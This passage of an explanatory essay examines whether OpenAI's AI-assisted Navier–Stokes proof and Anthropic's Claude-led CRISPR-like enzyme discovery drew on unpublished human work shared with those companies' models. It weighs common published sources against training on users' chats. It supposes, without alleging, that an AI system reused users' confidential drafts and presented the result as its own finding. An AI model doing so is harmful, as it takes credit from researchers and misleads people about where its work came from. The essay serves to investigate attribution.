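The most likely common source is the published work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both efforts relied heavily on this work, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it.

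Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a flow from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution that needs only a smooth force, but together the layers produce a blowup. By 2023 they had used such methods to obtain a blowup for a version of the Euler equations. However, the forces for all the layers added up to a rough one, which the prize problem does not allow. The remaining step was to find layers whose combined force stayed smooth, and both AI-assisted efforts appear to have done this.

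A model could have learned to use layers from the published papers, so the fact that both proofs use them is not evidence that it drew on the pair's drafts. That evidence has to come from how each proof keeps the force smooth. If both make the same arbitrary choices there, such as the same odd rate for shrinking the layers, the drafts become a much more likely source. Buckmaster and Alpöge have their drafts and OpenAI's proof is public, so they can make this comparison. Buckmaster had not yet seen the proof when he wrote his statement, and he said that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

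OpenAI's own logs could show how the idea entered the work. The Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens, too many for a person to read, but a program could search them for the first mention of layers or of Martínez-Zoroa. If an agent opened one of the Madrid papers shortly before its group took up the method, that would be strong evidence for the common source. Like the notebooks of Newton and Leibniz, the logs would be most useful if someone other than their owner could confirm the dates.

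### The rumor as information

Both sides agree that the rumor mattered. Live Science reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Without that work, OpenAI might have started later or used its agents for something else. The timing of OpenAI's proof therefore depended on the pair's work, even if its content did not.

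According to OpenAI, the rumor was that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumor did not include a method, and it was wrong about the pair, who had solved the Euler problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck says he was surprised to learn on the call with Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler. If so, OpenAI's team had probably not been reading the drafts, which would have shown which equations the pair had solved. OpenAI's internal messages from before the call should show what its staff believed.

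The content of the rumor matters because a few words can save a great deal of work. OpenAI says it began with all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved the Euler problem. Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. A team that had heard "Navier–Stokes, with a force" could have put every agent on versions C and D from the start. Such a hint would make the choice of a force much less independent than it looked, even though it contained no part of the proof. Buckmaster says that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, but he does not say what the information was. The people who passed it on could clarify this.

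### What a company's records can show

The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. The company and its staff have since made several statements, each covering a different route. The last one in the table is what OpenAI told *The New York Times* on September 9, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

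| Statement | What it rules out, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck says that OpenAI did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models | Staff giving the work to the agents | Training |
| The Next Web reports that research chief Mark Chen said nobody, human or AI, searched user data to solve the problem | Looking up the drafts during the effort | Training |
| OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage helped improve its models | Direct access to the drafts | Training on de-identified data |
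| OpenAI says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months cannot have influenced the system | Training on those prompts | Older prompts, and Alpöge's |

The first statement about de-identified data may be accurate, though it sounds evasive. De-identifying a conversation removes whatever connects it to a person and leaves the mathematics. A company that then searches its training data for Buckmaster's name or account will find nothing, even if his argument is there. Measures that protect users' privacy thus make it harder to find out whether a model learned from their conversations. OpenAI would have to search for the equations and constructions in the drafts, which Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply.

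A day later OpenAI was certain it could rule out two months of recent prompts, but it did not publish the evidence. One plausible explanation is that user data takes more than two months to enter training, in which case the company could rule out those prompts from its training schedule without searching them.

The statement covers the two months back to July 9, which include the Euler result of August 15. But the pair had been working for about a year, and before that result they had obtained a blowup with a smooth force for a related equation, which describes flow through porous material. If they drafted that argument in Codex before July, the statement doesn't cover it, although the argument may contain the step that the published work lacked.

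Checking account types and settings would easily settle some of this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. According to Live Science, it was unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. If he had a business account or had opted out from the start, OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on his sessions, assuming it followed its own rules. Alpöge's settings also matter if he used his own account.

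If the settings allowed training, an investigator would need a list of the user data in each stage of the new model's training, the dates OpenAI collected it, and proof that nobody had changed the list since. The list would have to include synthetic data, because the earlier models that generated it could have been trained on the chats. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

On the public evidence, the Madrid papers and the rumor can explain the similarities that outsiders have described without the drafts, but the evidence does not rule the drafts out. The two sides also disagree about whether Bubeck tried to keep Alpöge's name off a paper, which matters for how OpenAI treated the pair but is not evidence about where the proof came from.

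### Anthropic's enzyme system

Biologists adapted CRISPR, a defense system that bacteria use against viruses, into a gene-editing tool and have looked for similar systems ever since. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Nobody knew its function as of early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

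Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude, so copying may have been possible. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested.

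Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If both statements are true, they rule out the two most direct ways of copying. But according to its own training summary, Anthropic may train on some chats if users agree, so the denial needs to be more specific. Anthropic could say which model the agents used, when that model's training ended, and whether the Copenhagen team's accounts had ever allowed training.

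Shared data is a stronger rival explanation here than it is for a proof. An enzyme system exists in bacteria, and its genes are in databases that anyone can search. Two groups that search the same databases for relatives of CRISPR with similar methods should often find the same ones, as with the ordinary listings in the *Feist* directories. Other biologists have said that the systems were already known. If so, published work may be another common source, and neither side has a strong claim to have been first.

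The match is less surprising if few systems were left to find or if the agents found many. Suppose the databases contained 30 unreported systems, all equally easy to detect, and the Copenhagen team had found one. If the agents also found one, it would be the team's system by chance about 3% of the time. If they found ten, the ten would include the team's system about a third of the time. In practice some systems are much easier to detect than others, so chance matches should be more common than these figures.

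Each group's choices are better evidence than the enzymes. Both groups had to decide where to begin the search, how similar two genes must be to count as related, and which bacteria to use as examples. If the agents used the same unusual cutoff as the Copenhagen team, or left out the same branch of the family for no biological reason, shared databases would not explain the match. The two groups could also compare the database entries on their lists. If the agents' list had many members that the Copenhagen team never found, that would suggest the agents did their own search, though it would not show why they started looking there.

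The agents' instructions would help test Mestre's suggestion about human guidance. If Anthropic's staff asked only for anything that resembled CRISPR, the agents chose the family of enzymes themselves. If the staff named the family, we would need to know where they had heard of it. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first shared its work. If that model found the same system from the same instructions, the discovery could be explained without the chats.
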